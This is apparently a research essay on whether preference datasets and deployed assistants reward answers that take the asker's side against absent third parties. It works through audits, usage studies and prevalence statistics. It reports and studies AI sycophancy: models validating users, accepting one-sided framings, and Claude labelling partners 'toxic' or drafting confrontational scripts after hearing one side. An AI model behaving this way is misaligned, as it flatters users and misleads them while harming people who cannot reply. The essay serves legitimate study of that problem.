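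The advice result also mixes human ratings from PRISM with GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback. The researchers sampled HH-RLHF pairs at random, without selecting for advice. If they drew on both parts of the dataset in proportion to their size, about a quarter of the pairs came from red-team conversations. Refusing a harmful request, such as one for help robbing a dentist, is unlikely to validate the asker, so the HH-RLHF figures are weak evidence about ordinary personal disputes.

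None of the behaviours amounts to partiality. Suppose the asker with the messy flatmate gets an answer that sympathises with her and suggests finding out whether the flatmate is ill before involving the landlord. This answer is validating and indirect, yet it is kinder to the flatmate than one that only supplies a stern complaint. A rater who chose it would add to the positive margins for both validation and indirectness while choosing the better outcome for the absent flatmate.

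Cheng and colleagues give a real example in which the indirect answer is gentler on the absent person. An asker describes a boyfriend who has started vaping and seems to lie about everything. The human adviser recommends ending the relationship, while GPT-4o suggests open communication and professional help. Ending the relationship may well be the better advice for the asker, but it's harder on the boyfriend.

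The measure closest to partiality is whether an assistant accepts the asker's framing. Cheng and colleagues mention a question about how to approach a "difficult" coworker. An assistant can side with the asker by accepting that description, even though the coworker might describe the same events very differently. Raters showed no significant preference on this measure, which is some evidence against the idea that they reward one-sided answers.

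This isn't strong evidence, because the measure covers much more than descriptions of other people. It also covers cases like a longboarder who wants to become fearless after several bad falls, where challenging the framing means defending his fear. The 18% in the advice sample also looks low, since the same researchers found that current models accept the asker's framing in 88% of advice questions. The older models in these datasets may have behaved differently, or the 18% may be the share of answers that challenged the framing. Either way, the preferred and dispreferred answers were almost the same on this measure.

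GPT-4o's judgements add some noise. In the first version, they matched the majority of three human annotators on 83–91% of the 150 answers sampled for each behaviour. Cheng and colleagues note that GPT-4o sometimes labelled an answer as validating because it contained the word "empathetic", even when it was only advising the asker to be empathetic. In conflict requests, this mistake would count advice to show empathy for a flatmate as siding with the asker.

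### When the asker's claim is wrong

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit at Meta built around the distinction between sycophancy and warranted agreement. For example, an assistant that agrees with a complaint about a filthy kitchen isn't being sycophantic if the kitchen is filthy.

The audit sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment and kept those that contained at least one claim. This left 12,759 examples from Arena (about 26%), 18,060 from HH-RLHF (about 36%) and 10,964 from Community Alignment (about 22%). These percentages assume samples of 50,000 and would be higher for any smaller sample.

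Community Alignment asks raters to choose among four answers at a time. The researchers split these choices into 32,891 pairs, almost exactly three per choice, as they would by pairing the chosen answer with each of the other three. A hundred pairs may therefore come from only about 34 choices.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). It also labelled the claim's topic and whether the claim was valid. In tests, the grading method matched the majority of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 examples and the judgement of five experts on 92 of 99 others. The three authors had discussed their conflicting labels before finalising them, so the first test may have been easier than grading a fresh set of disputed cases.

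The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Arena mainly because it has fewer ties. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in both datasets, compared with 52–53% in Community Alignment. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 59% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36, and 52.5% to about 0.10. A reward model with agreeableness as its only input would learn a mild preference for it from HH-RLHF or Arena and almost none from Community Alignment. Real reward models take the whole answer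 as input, and some of the preference may be for qualities that often accompany agreement.

When the team repeated the grading with two other models, the margins were in the same direction and Community Alignment's was still the smallest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that Community Alignment's raters chose the single most agreeable of the four answers only 5.3% of the time. Since 70% of the pairs were ties, though, there may often have been no single most agreeable answer to choose.

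The overall margins include many claims that deserve agreement. The next table separates some of the claims by validity and subject and gives their net margins in percentage points.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the asker's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
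| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fairly well but fits Arena's moral claims badly, because the margin there is largest for invalid claims, followed by contested and then valid ones. The +23.4 result comes closest in these audits to showing that people reward an assistant for taking their side when they are in the wrong.

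The result may be based on a small number of comparisons. The researchers report only groups with more than 100 comparisons. In a group just over that size, a margin of −2.3 would amount to two or three comparisons, and a margin of +23.4 to about 24.

It's also unclear how many of these claims concern a private conflict. The grader used "invalid" for claims that can be refuted and a separate label for claims that rest on faith or values. An invalid moral claim could be an asker's insistence that he owes his flatmate nothing, made while describing a loan he never repaid, or a false and insulting generalisation about an ethnic group. The generalisation harms absent people, but an asker who wants the assistant to endorse it has no ordinary interest to weigh against theirs.

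The manager's request for a reference letter shows the opposite problem. Her account is true, so a preference for letter A wouldn't count as sycophancy, even if the rater gave little weight to the next employer. The email asking the supplier to wait 60 days may contain no claim, and the filter would then remove it before anyone looked at the answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues include "false balance toward absent parties" in their list of forms that inappropriate agreement can take. None of the seven types of answer on the grading scale is specific to this, so the margins can't show how often it occurred or whether raters liked it.

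Their measure of stakes has a similar gap, because it records how consequential the user's claim is but not whether the consequences fall on the asker or on someone else. As stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena, shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and barely changed in Community Alignment. The Arena result would be worrying if it came from disputes in which another person had a lot to lose, but it might equally come from questions about the asker's health or savings.

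Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ because they put raters in different roles. An Arena visitor may vote for the answer she likes, while a Community Alignment annotator may pay more attention to values because the project is about values. Rating one's own request can't fully explain the difference, because the HH-RLHF workers did that too. But those workers could invent their problems, and may have cared less about being right.

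The red-team conversations could also explain part of the difference. The researchers describe the HH-RLHF task as choosing the more helpful answer, which is true only of the helpfulness part of the dataset. If their sample also included the harmlessness part, many of its invalid moral claims would come from workers trying to provoke the model, and the reversed labels would favor answers that push back. This would lower HH-RLHF's margins for invalid claims, and perhaps for high stakes, even if ordinary users don't welcome correction.

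Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. An assistant trained on it might then accept a user's one-sided story about a conflict with a flatmate, even though no rater ever preferred such an answer.

### From preferences to trained assistants

The Meta team ran a training experiment with an AI judge but didn't train any models on the preference labels. The experiment is relevant to datasets such as UltraFeedback, where a model did the rating. The team searched 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with AI for 20 that were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. The 20 included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote two sets of grading criteria for each value, one that emphasized it and one that favored its opposite.

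The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps under each set. Their method, GRPO, generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that the judge scores above the group's average. On separate test questions, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised the value, 36.9% when they favoured its opposite, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The difference between the first two rates was small, but it went the same way for all 20 values. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went both ways.

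The criteria for user-centricity, one of the 20 values, reward answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". Because a quarrel with a flatmate is part of the user's situation, a judge that follows this rule would have a reason to mark down an answer that mentions what the flatmate might say. The rule sounds harmless when someone is choosing a bedtime routine. GPT-4 used other criteria for UltraFeedback, so the experiment doesn't show that UltraFeedback's labels penalize answers for mentioning the other person's side.

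It's also uncertain how much the preference stage contributes to the behaviour of finished models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example prompts with good answers before training it on preferences. After this fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Across three benchmarks and the three families, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

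One of the benchmarks was ELEPHANT, so these results can be compared with the audit of preference data. Each score below averages several ELEPHANT measures, including validation and indirectness.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

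Most of the increase came before the models learned from any comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than human preferences. But developers often get example answers from other assistants, which may themselves have learned from human feedback, so preferences could also influence the earlier stage.

The scores in the table leave out ELEPHANT's test that uses both sides of a dispute, so they don't show when a model starts siding with whoever tells the story. Cheng and colleagues didn't apply that test to the preference datasets either. The test needs an account from each side, and a preference dataset normally has only the asker's.

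### What the counts include and miss

Each count below is a proxy for the number of conflict requests. The last column shows whether the count is probably too high or too low, based on what it includes and leaves out. The broad counts of claims are almost certainly too high, because they can include claims about history or software as well as claims about neighbours. The direction of the error is harder to judge for UltraFeedback, because letters and plans may also affect other people.

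| Proxy | Count and share | Includes | Leaves out | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions in PRISM (Cheng and colleagues) | 946, about 12% of conversations | Questions that affect only the asker | Business requests; prompts in other languages | Probably too high |
| Personal questions in UltraFeedback (same search) | 99, under 0.2% of prompts | Questions that affect only the asker | Letters and plans that mainly concern others | Unclear |
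| Personal questions in LMSYS chats (same search) | 359, either 0.04% or 1.1% depending on the source | Questions that affect only the asker | Business requests; prompts in other languages | Unclear |
| Advice seeking in UltraFeedback (Djuhera and colleagues) | About 2,300, 3.9% of prompts | Advice on purchases and hobbies | Requests for writing, editing or planning | Unclear |
| Business, psychology and career topics in Arena (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | About 2,200, 12% of the comparisons they kept | Slogans, definitions and career tips | Ties; longer conversations; disputes under other topics | Probably too high |
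| Examples with a claim in Arena (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | 12,759, at least 26% of the sample | Claims about any subject | Requests without a claim | Much too high |
| Examples with a claim in HH-RLHF (same audit) | 18,060, at least 36% of the sample | Claims about any subject | Requests without a claim | Much too high |
| Examples with a claim in Community Alignment (same audit) | 10,964, at least 22% of the sample | Claims about any subject | Requests without a claim | Much too high |
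| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims (same audit) | More than 100 comparisons in each of the three datasets | Prejudice and public controversies | Disputes in which the asker's claims are true | Unclear, since the count is only a minimum |

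## How often people bring such requests to deployed assistants

The public datasets may contain few conflict requests because people seldom make them, or because the collectors gathered prompts in ways that missed them. Studies of how people use ChatGPT and Claude can help show which explanation is right, since the people in their samples wanted answers for their own reasons. None of these studies counts conflict requests, but they do show how often people ask about relationships and how often they want something written. Two also briefly discuss the people outside the conversation.

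### Relationships and personal guidance

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes the results and reports that relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, compared with 4.2% for programming.

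Like the topic labels for the preference datasets, that 1.9% mixes requests that involve a conflict with requests that don't.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A Claude model then identified 37,657 conversations, or about 6%, in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Relationships therefore accounted for about 0.7% of all 639,000 conversations, and careers for about 1.5%.

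Some of the relationship conversations clearly involved a dispute. Anthropic judged Claude's answers sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In another, it read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness, which needn't involve a conflict. Anthropic doesn't report how often each pattern occurred.

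The definition of guidance also excludes many conflict requests. It covers "Should I complain to the landlord about my flatmate?" but probably not "Write to the landlord about my flatmate", because there the asker has already decided what to do.

### Absent people in the Claude studies

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to coding absent people. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, take over her moral judgements, or make decisions for her that ought to reflect her own values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

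The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations, about 0.5% of the sample, with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's value judgements. These judgements were most often about people in the user's life. In some romantic disputes, Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and in other quarrels it divided the blame by percentage. Another analysis covered 13,172 conversations (0.9%) in which Claude might have taken over the user's actions. These most often concerned personal relationships, and the most common mechanism was a complete script the user could send. The same conversation can appear in both groups, so the two percentages can't be added.

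These figures are poor estimates of how common conflict requests are, because Sharma and colleagues were looking for harm to the user. A manager who knows exactly what she wants in a reference letter isn't giving up her judgement, so her request would probably go unflagged however much it harmed the next employer. Someone who asks for a script to use with a crush could be flagged even though it would harm nobody else. A model also coded summaries of groups of similar conversations (141 groups for value judgements), so the findings about who was being judged are approximate.

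In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. Users may enjoy hearing a firm verdict against a partner or neighbour. But a thumbs-up rates only one answer, so it can't show whether the same users would have preferred a fairer verdict from Claude.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, classified 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 by what was at stake. Their "consequential" tier covers tasks that affect external stakeholders, are difficult to undo, or could have a large impact inside an organisation. Their "high-stakes" tier covers irreversible tasks and those with major public, financial or legal effects. Together, the two tiers make up 56% of the conversations that had a task to assess. Because 34% of all conversations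 had no such task, the tiers make up about 37% of the whole sample. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic summarises the result as "over half of Claude conversations", which is true only if the conversations without a task are left out.

Even 37% is far too high an estimate of the share of conflict requests. For example, Shao and colleagues class a student's speech about the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar as consequential, partly because it could affect the student's grade, but the student's interests don't conflict with those of the Rohingya. Their example of a high-stakes task, a letter asking an office to stop a trademark registration, is much closer to a conflict request. Someone presumably wants that registration, but they put the letter in the top tier because it is a potential legal filing that involves rights, deadlines and money. Their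 scheme has no place to record that another party would lose if the letter succeeded.

The classification is also less reliable than the sample size suggests. For each question, the team compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations. Initial accuracy was 56%, and the team revised the instructions until the labels matched completely on the same ten. This doesn't show how well the instructions work on new conversations.

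The studies in the table use different units and categories, so their shares can't be ranked as estimates of the same thing.

| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share | Absent people coded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages | Not by the topic labels |
| Anthropic, personal guidance | About 639,000 Claude conversations | Requests for personal guidance | About 6%, including 0.7% on relationships | Not by the topic labels |
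| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements | About 0.5% | Only within the flagged conversations |
| Shao and colleagues | 249,834 Claude conversations | Consequential and high-stakes tasks | About 37% | Only as an audience or as stakeholders |

### Complaints, appeals and other writing

People in a dispute often want a document, such as a complaint about a builder, an appeal against a school's decision, a bad review of a restaurant, or a reply to a buyer who offered too little. Each document is meant to get the asker something, usually at the expense of the person it addresses or describes, whereas advice often affects only the asker.

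Writing is also a much larger category. According to United Nations University, it made up 24% of ChatGPT use at the end of the study period, compared with 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection. If one in 12 writing messages involved a conflict, there would be more of them than messages of any kind in the relationship category. Nobody has published the true proportion. Many writing requests, such as those for a cover letter or a translated menu, involve no opponent that a reader could identify from the prompt.

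Topic labels don't show the difference here too, since an email that thanks a supplier and one that presses a supplier to wait for payment are both business correspondence. To separate them, a classifier would have to identify what the recipient could lose.

About two-thirds of ChatGPT writing tasks involve changing text that the user supplied. The instruction may be only "make this sound more professional" while the conflict is entirely in the pasted text, so anyone who classifies the instruction alone will miss it. Editing requests may also produce weaker contrast pairs, because an assistant has less control over the contents of a complaint when it polishes a finished draft than when it writes one from a few notes. It could still soften an accusation or point out that the person accused has no chance to reply.

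The studies of Claude also suggest that disputes extend well beyond personal advice. Shao and colleagues found that legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, about 24%. This work included regulatory filings and contracts, and contracts almost by definition involve another party. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the research by Sharma and colleagues, gives the example of a confrontational message that Claude drafts and the user sends unchanged. The concern is that the sender may regret it. The wording also matters to the recipient, so a count of conflict requests would have to include the message even if the sender did not regret it.

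Users don't always send what the assistant writes. In Shao and colleagues' sample, users substantially reworked the output in 60% of consequential conversations. The draft a rater would judge may therefore differ a good deal from the text that reaches a third party, such as a landlord.

### From a share to a number

A small share of a very large total can still be a large number. To convert one to the other, multiply the share by the volume. Suppose that conflict requests make up 0.5% of messages and that an assistant receives a billion messages a week. Both inputs are illustrative:

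0.005 × 1,000,000,000 = 5,000,000 messages a week

If the share of conflict requests were ten times smaller, there would still be 500,000 a week. This example uses a cautious message volume. United Nations University estimates that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 17.5 billion a week. At that volume, the measured 1.9% share for relationships and personal reflection would be roughly 330 million messages a week, and a 0.5% share for conflict requests, which has not been measured, would be about 88 million.

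A dispute can take many messages, so counting messages overstates the number of disputes. Shao and colleagues found that conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones. If an average dispute takes ten messages, five million messages come from half a million disputes. Disputes that run longer than other conversations also make up a larger share of messages than of conversations. If 1% of conversations are disputes and they run twice as long as the others, they supply about 2% of the messages.

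Sharma and colleagues similarly converted a share of conversations into a daily count. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of their sample, which would mean about 76,000 cases a day, assuming 100 million daily conversations. The rate was measured on Claude and may not hold for an assistant with different users, so the daily count is better read as an order of magnitude.

The same arithmetic gives much smaller numbers for the preference datasets. If 0.5% of each dataset were conflict requests, PRISM's 8,011 conversations would contain about 40, the early Arena release of 33,000 conversations about 165, and UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts about 300. Requests that people make millions of times a week could therefore be scarce in every public dataset, even if the collectors had sampled real use perfectly.

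### How the datasets compare with real use

The datasets are imperfect samples of real use, and the audits described earlier suggest that collection methods strongly affected what they contain. Personal questions make up about 12% of PRISM's conversations but under 0.2% of UltraFeedback's prompts. The closest usage figures are 1.9% for ChatGPT and about 6% for Claude. UltraFeedback therefore seems to underrepresent personal questions by a factor of ten or more, a gap too large for differences in definition alone to explain. PRISM seems to overrepresent them, which is consistent with its values brief.

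Writing may also be underrepresented. Creative writing and editing together make up 8.7% of UltraFeedback, compared with 24% for writing in ChatGPT. If most conflict requests are for complaints and negotiation messages, this gap could matter more than the one in personal questions. It's harder to interpret, though, because a classifier might count an email as writing in ChatGPT but as another task in UltraFeedback.

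Whether Chatbot Arena has too much technical material depends on which assistant it is compared with. More than a third of the early release concerned engineering, technology or computer science. That is far above ChatGPT's 4.2% for programming but close to the roughly 40% that Sharma and colleagues report for software development on Claude.

The way collectors gathered prompts explains much of the difference between datasets in how often personal questions appear, and probably some of the shortage of conflict requests in UltraFeedback. These comparisons don't show that conflict requests make up a large share of real use, since people can ask for personal guidance or a letter without opposing anyone.

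Companies don't publish their assistants' logs, so outsiders can't count these requests in them. Outsiders can read WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, but Anthropic reports that it leans toward casual and creative use. Some questions that Anthropic's outside partners had tested on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. A count of conflict requests in WildChat would be useful, but it might not hold for other assistants.

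Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, which produced the study by Shao and colleagues, offers a more direct method. The researchers write a fixed set of questions, Claude answers them for each conversation, and the researchers receive only totals and summaries. One question could ask whether a request would leave an identifiable absent party worse off. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation if a question demands one, even with little evidence. If asked whom a recipe request might harm, for example, Claude could name someone even when the request harms nobody. The question would therefore need an explicit option for "nobody", and someone would have to check the answers on conversations that people are allowed to read.

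Such a count would still miss many business disputes, because the pilot included no data from Claude's Team, Enterprise or API customers. The email asking a small supplier to wait 60 days for payment could easily come from one of those customers.

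## Why the existing data cannot settle the question either way

To count the conflict requests in the public preference datasets, researchers could read prompts themselves or have a language model label them all, but both methods work poorly when the requests are rare. Even a good count would not be enough, because a conflict request provides evidence about partiality only if its two answers treat the absent person differently.

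### Counting something rare

Suppose a language model labels 10,000 prompts, 1% of which are conflict requests. It flags 90% of the conflict requests (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the other prompts unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other prompts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All prompts | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

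The model flags 585 of 10,000 prompts, or 5.85%, which is almost six times the true share. Only 90 of the flagged prompts, about 15%, are conflict requests. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 99 ordinary prompts for every conflict request.

Pinterest has the same difficulty when it estimates how many views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged views are false alarms. A model that misses a tenth of the conflict requests lowers the count by only a tenth, but one that wrongly flags 5% of the other requests can multiply the count several times over.

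A researcher who knows the model's error rates can correct for them. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the flagged share, p, consists of the real cases that the model catches and the ordinary prompts that it wrongly flags. With prevalence π, sensitivity s and specificity c:

p = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

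π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 / 0.85, which is the correct 1%.

Because 0.0085 is a small difference between larger numbers, a slight error in the assumed specificity can exceed it. If the researcher assumes a specificity of 95% but the true value is 94%, the model flags 6.84% of the prompts and the formula gives a prevalence of 2.2%. If the true value is 96%, the formula gives a negative prevalence under the same assumption.

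Researchers estimate these error rates from human-labelled examples, which are often few. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether paired items from different peer reviewers were similar. It was right about 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its specificity of 96.8% is better than in the example, but with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty may be acceptable when measuring something common, but it makes the judge useless for measuring something with a prevalence of 1%.

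The researchers set their corrected estimate to zero whenever the model flagged less than 3.2% of pairs, since the formula would otherwise give a negative number. This is sensible for a single estimate but biases the average of many upward. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), which tested the same formula in simulated antibody surveys, found that it overestimated prevalence when true prevalence was at most 5% and specificity was at most 95%. Raising negative estimates to zero caused most of this bias, because nothing lowered the estimates that were too high.

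At a prevalence of 1%, reading a random sample may be a better use of time than checking a classifier. Suppose a researcher has time to read 7,300 prompts. If she uses ordinary prompts to measure the classifier's specificity, she learns it to within about half a percentage point, which leaves an error of about 0.6 points in the corrected prevalence. If she instead reads a random sample and counts the conflict requests herself, her margin of error is about 0.2 points.

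The model can still help her choose what to read. Dobi and colleagues make items with high risk scores more likely to be selected, then weight each item by the inverse of its selection probability. An item ten times as likely as usual to be selected counts a tenth as much. The sample then contains more rare cases without inflating the estimate, as long as every item has some chance of being selected.

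A model's report that it found nothing is very weak evidence without such a check. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for defects in the work of transaction agents, includes a case in which the judge flagged nothing. The paper notes that this result puts no limit on the true rate, since a judge that missed every defect would also flag nothing.

If a careful human reader finds no conflict requests in a random sample of prompts, that limits how common they are likely to be. If 1% of prompts were conflict requests, the chance of finding none in 300 random prompts would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. More generally, if an event doesn't occur in n observations, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Finding no case in 300 prompts therefore still allows a prevalence of about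 1%, which would mean 600 conflict requests in UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 prompts without a case.

The rule works only if the reader recognises every case she sees. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies the rule to drug trials that report no side effects, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If a reader would recognise only 60% of conflict requests, reading 300 prompts is equivalent to reading 180 without missing any, and the limit rises to about 1.7%.

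### From prompts to usable comparisons

Even a correct count overstates how much evidence a dataset contains, because only contrast pairs can show how raters value the absent party. The number of usable comparisons is:

dataset size × prevalence × share that are contrast pairs

If 1% of 50,000 comparisons involve conflict requests and 30% of those have contrast pairs, the dataset contains 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 150 usable comparisons. Both percentages are illustrative. With 0.3% and 10%, there are only 15 usable comparisons, and with 3% and 50%, there are 750.

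The share of contrast pairs could well be low, because models tend to answer alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 21 models everyday questions and checked whether the answers expressed particular values, such as traditional rather than secular ones. In 60–80% of cases, none of a model's four answers expressed traditional values, or none expressed "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security.

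Nobody has measured how often four answers to a conflict request all treat the absent party alike. If this happens often, hiring more raters to judge the same answers won't help. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of limit on PRISM's prompts, using an AI judge to pick whichever answer better matched a chosen value. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers moved hardly any closer to that value, but models fine-tuned on answers written to differ in their values beat the models they started from about 70–90% of the time. The prompts and the judge were the same, so the difference came from the answers.

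Some contrast pairs are also more informative than others. In the simple reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, the information in a comparison grows with the square of the difference between the two answers' features. A pair with half the contrast of another provides roughly a quarter of the information, so 150 of the weaker pairs might be worth about 40 of the stronger ones. Two letters to the landlord that differ only by a single softened adjective may technically be a contrast pair but contribute almost nothing.

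### How many comparisons a study needs

To work out how many comparisons a study needs, we can score each one +1 if the preferred answer favours the asker more than the other answer does, −1 if it favours her less, and 0 if they tie. The average score is the net margin, d. If q is the share of comparisons that aren't ties, each score has variance q − d², and the average of n independent scores has standard error √((q − d²)/n).

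Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test at the 5% level. This requires a true margin about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to pass the test and another 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time. Since 2.8² is 7.84, the approximate sample size is:

n = 7.84(q − d²)/d²

If half the comparisons are ties, detecting a 5-point margin (a 55–45 split among the comparisons that aren't ties) takes about 1,560 comparisons, and detecting a 10-point margin (a 60–40 split) takes about 384.

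The same formula gives the smallest margin that a sample of a given size can reliably detect. The table shows this margin for the personal questions that Cheng and colleagues found in three datasets, again assuming that half the comparisons are ties. The last column is based on a guess that only a third of the questions are conflict requests.

| Source of the questions | Questions | Smallest detectable margin, all questions | Smallest detectable margin, conflict requests only |
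|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 99 | 19 points | 31 points |
| LMSYS chats | 359 | 10 points | 18 points |
| PRISM | 946 | 6 points | 11 points |

By comparison, the overall margins for agreeable answers in the Meta audit ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 points. If raters' partiality is about as strong, even the PRISM questions are probably too few to detect it.

The 150 contrast pairs in the earlier example contain no ties, because a contrast pair by definition differs on the trait. With q therefore equal to 1, the smallest detectable margin is about 22 points, or a 61–39 split. That makes 150 pairs too few to reliably detect a preference as strong as Chatbot Arena's 59–41 split in favour of agreeable answers, which would take about 234.

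The effect could also be much smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement in Arena, and found it in the preferred answer alone in 10.9% of comparisons and in the rejected answer alone in 8.8%. Detecting a difference of about 2 points takes roughly 3,900 comparisons, because in most of them both answers or neither agreed inappropriately. If 1% of comparisons involved conflict requests, a dataset would need about 390,000 comparisons to include that many. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues call the largest open multilingual preference dataset, now has 233,319.

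Small samples can also mislead when they produce a significant result. With 99 comparisons, half of them ties, an observed margin is significant only if it is about 14 points or more. If the true margin were 5 points, any study of that size that detected it would report it at nearly three times its true size or more. This problem is common in language processing. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for these calculations, cites a finding by Card and colleagues that standard test sets are too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers report as significant.

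All these figures assume independent comparisons, but comparisons from one conversation often concern the same dispute. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to allow for such clusters. If the results within a cluster always agree, the cluster counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each result counts separately. For a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence, a difference that takes nine times as many observations to offset.

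### A worked case from Community Alignment

One group in the Meta audit shows how much these problems matter. In the US part of Community Alignment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at 342 pairs with a contested moral or interpersonal claim, which is about as close as their categories come to a private dispute. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 27.2% of the pairs, less agreeable in 22.2% and equally agreeable in 50.6%. The margin in favor of the more agreeable answer was 5 points, or 17 pairs.

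This result has no reported interval, but these shares are enough to calculate one. If the 342 pairs are independent, the standard error is √((0.494 − 0.0025)/342), or 3.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +12 points. But the pairs aren't independent, because they come from only 114 four-way choices, each of which supplies three pairs. If each choice counts only once, the interval widens to about −8 to +18 points.

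If only the pairing mattered, the right interval would probably lie between these two. It could be wider if a few raters or prompts account for many of the choices, since the typical Community Alignment annotator took part in 26 conversations and some prompts had at least ten raters.

Both intervals include zero, but also margins larger than any of the audit's overall results. The data are compatible with raters who strongly favour agreement on contested moral questions and with raters who mildly dislike it. If the true margin were 5 points, a study of this size would detect it between 12% and 26% of the time. As few as three raters could have erased the observed margin by choosing the least agreeable answer instead of the most agreeable one.

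The audit reports 16 groups for the US raters, with margins from −14.2 to +12.1 points, and picking out the most striking ones also risks mistaking chance for a real preference. If there were no real preferences and the groups were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 56%. *evalci* corrects for this across every comparison a researcher makes, but such corrections set a stricter significance threshold for each group and so require even larger samples.

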